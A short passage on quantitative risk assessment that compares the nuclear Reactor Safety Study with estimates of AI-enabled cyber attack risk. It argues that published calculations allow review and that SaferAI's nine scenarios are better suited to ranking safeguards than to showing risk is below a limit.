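Critics can add that people use risk estimates for purposes the analysts did not intend, as the NRC did when it used the Reactor Safety Study to reassure the public. But the Lewis group could find the faults in that study because Rasmussen's team had published its calculations. A developer who wrote only that the risk was acceptable would give reviewers no calculations to check.

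How good an estimate has to be depends on its use. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a limit on risk may require cautious estimates and upper bounds, while rougher estimates may be enough for choosing between safeguards. SaferAI's nine scenarios leave out too much to show that the total risk from AI-enabled cyber attacks is below any limit. With better evidence, similar models could help a company decide which safeguard to build first. Many practitioners already consider this kind of prioritization the most important use of conventional risk assessments. Even so, the ranking would be wrong if attackers could easily avoid the top-ranked safeguard.
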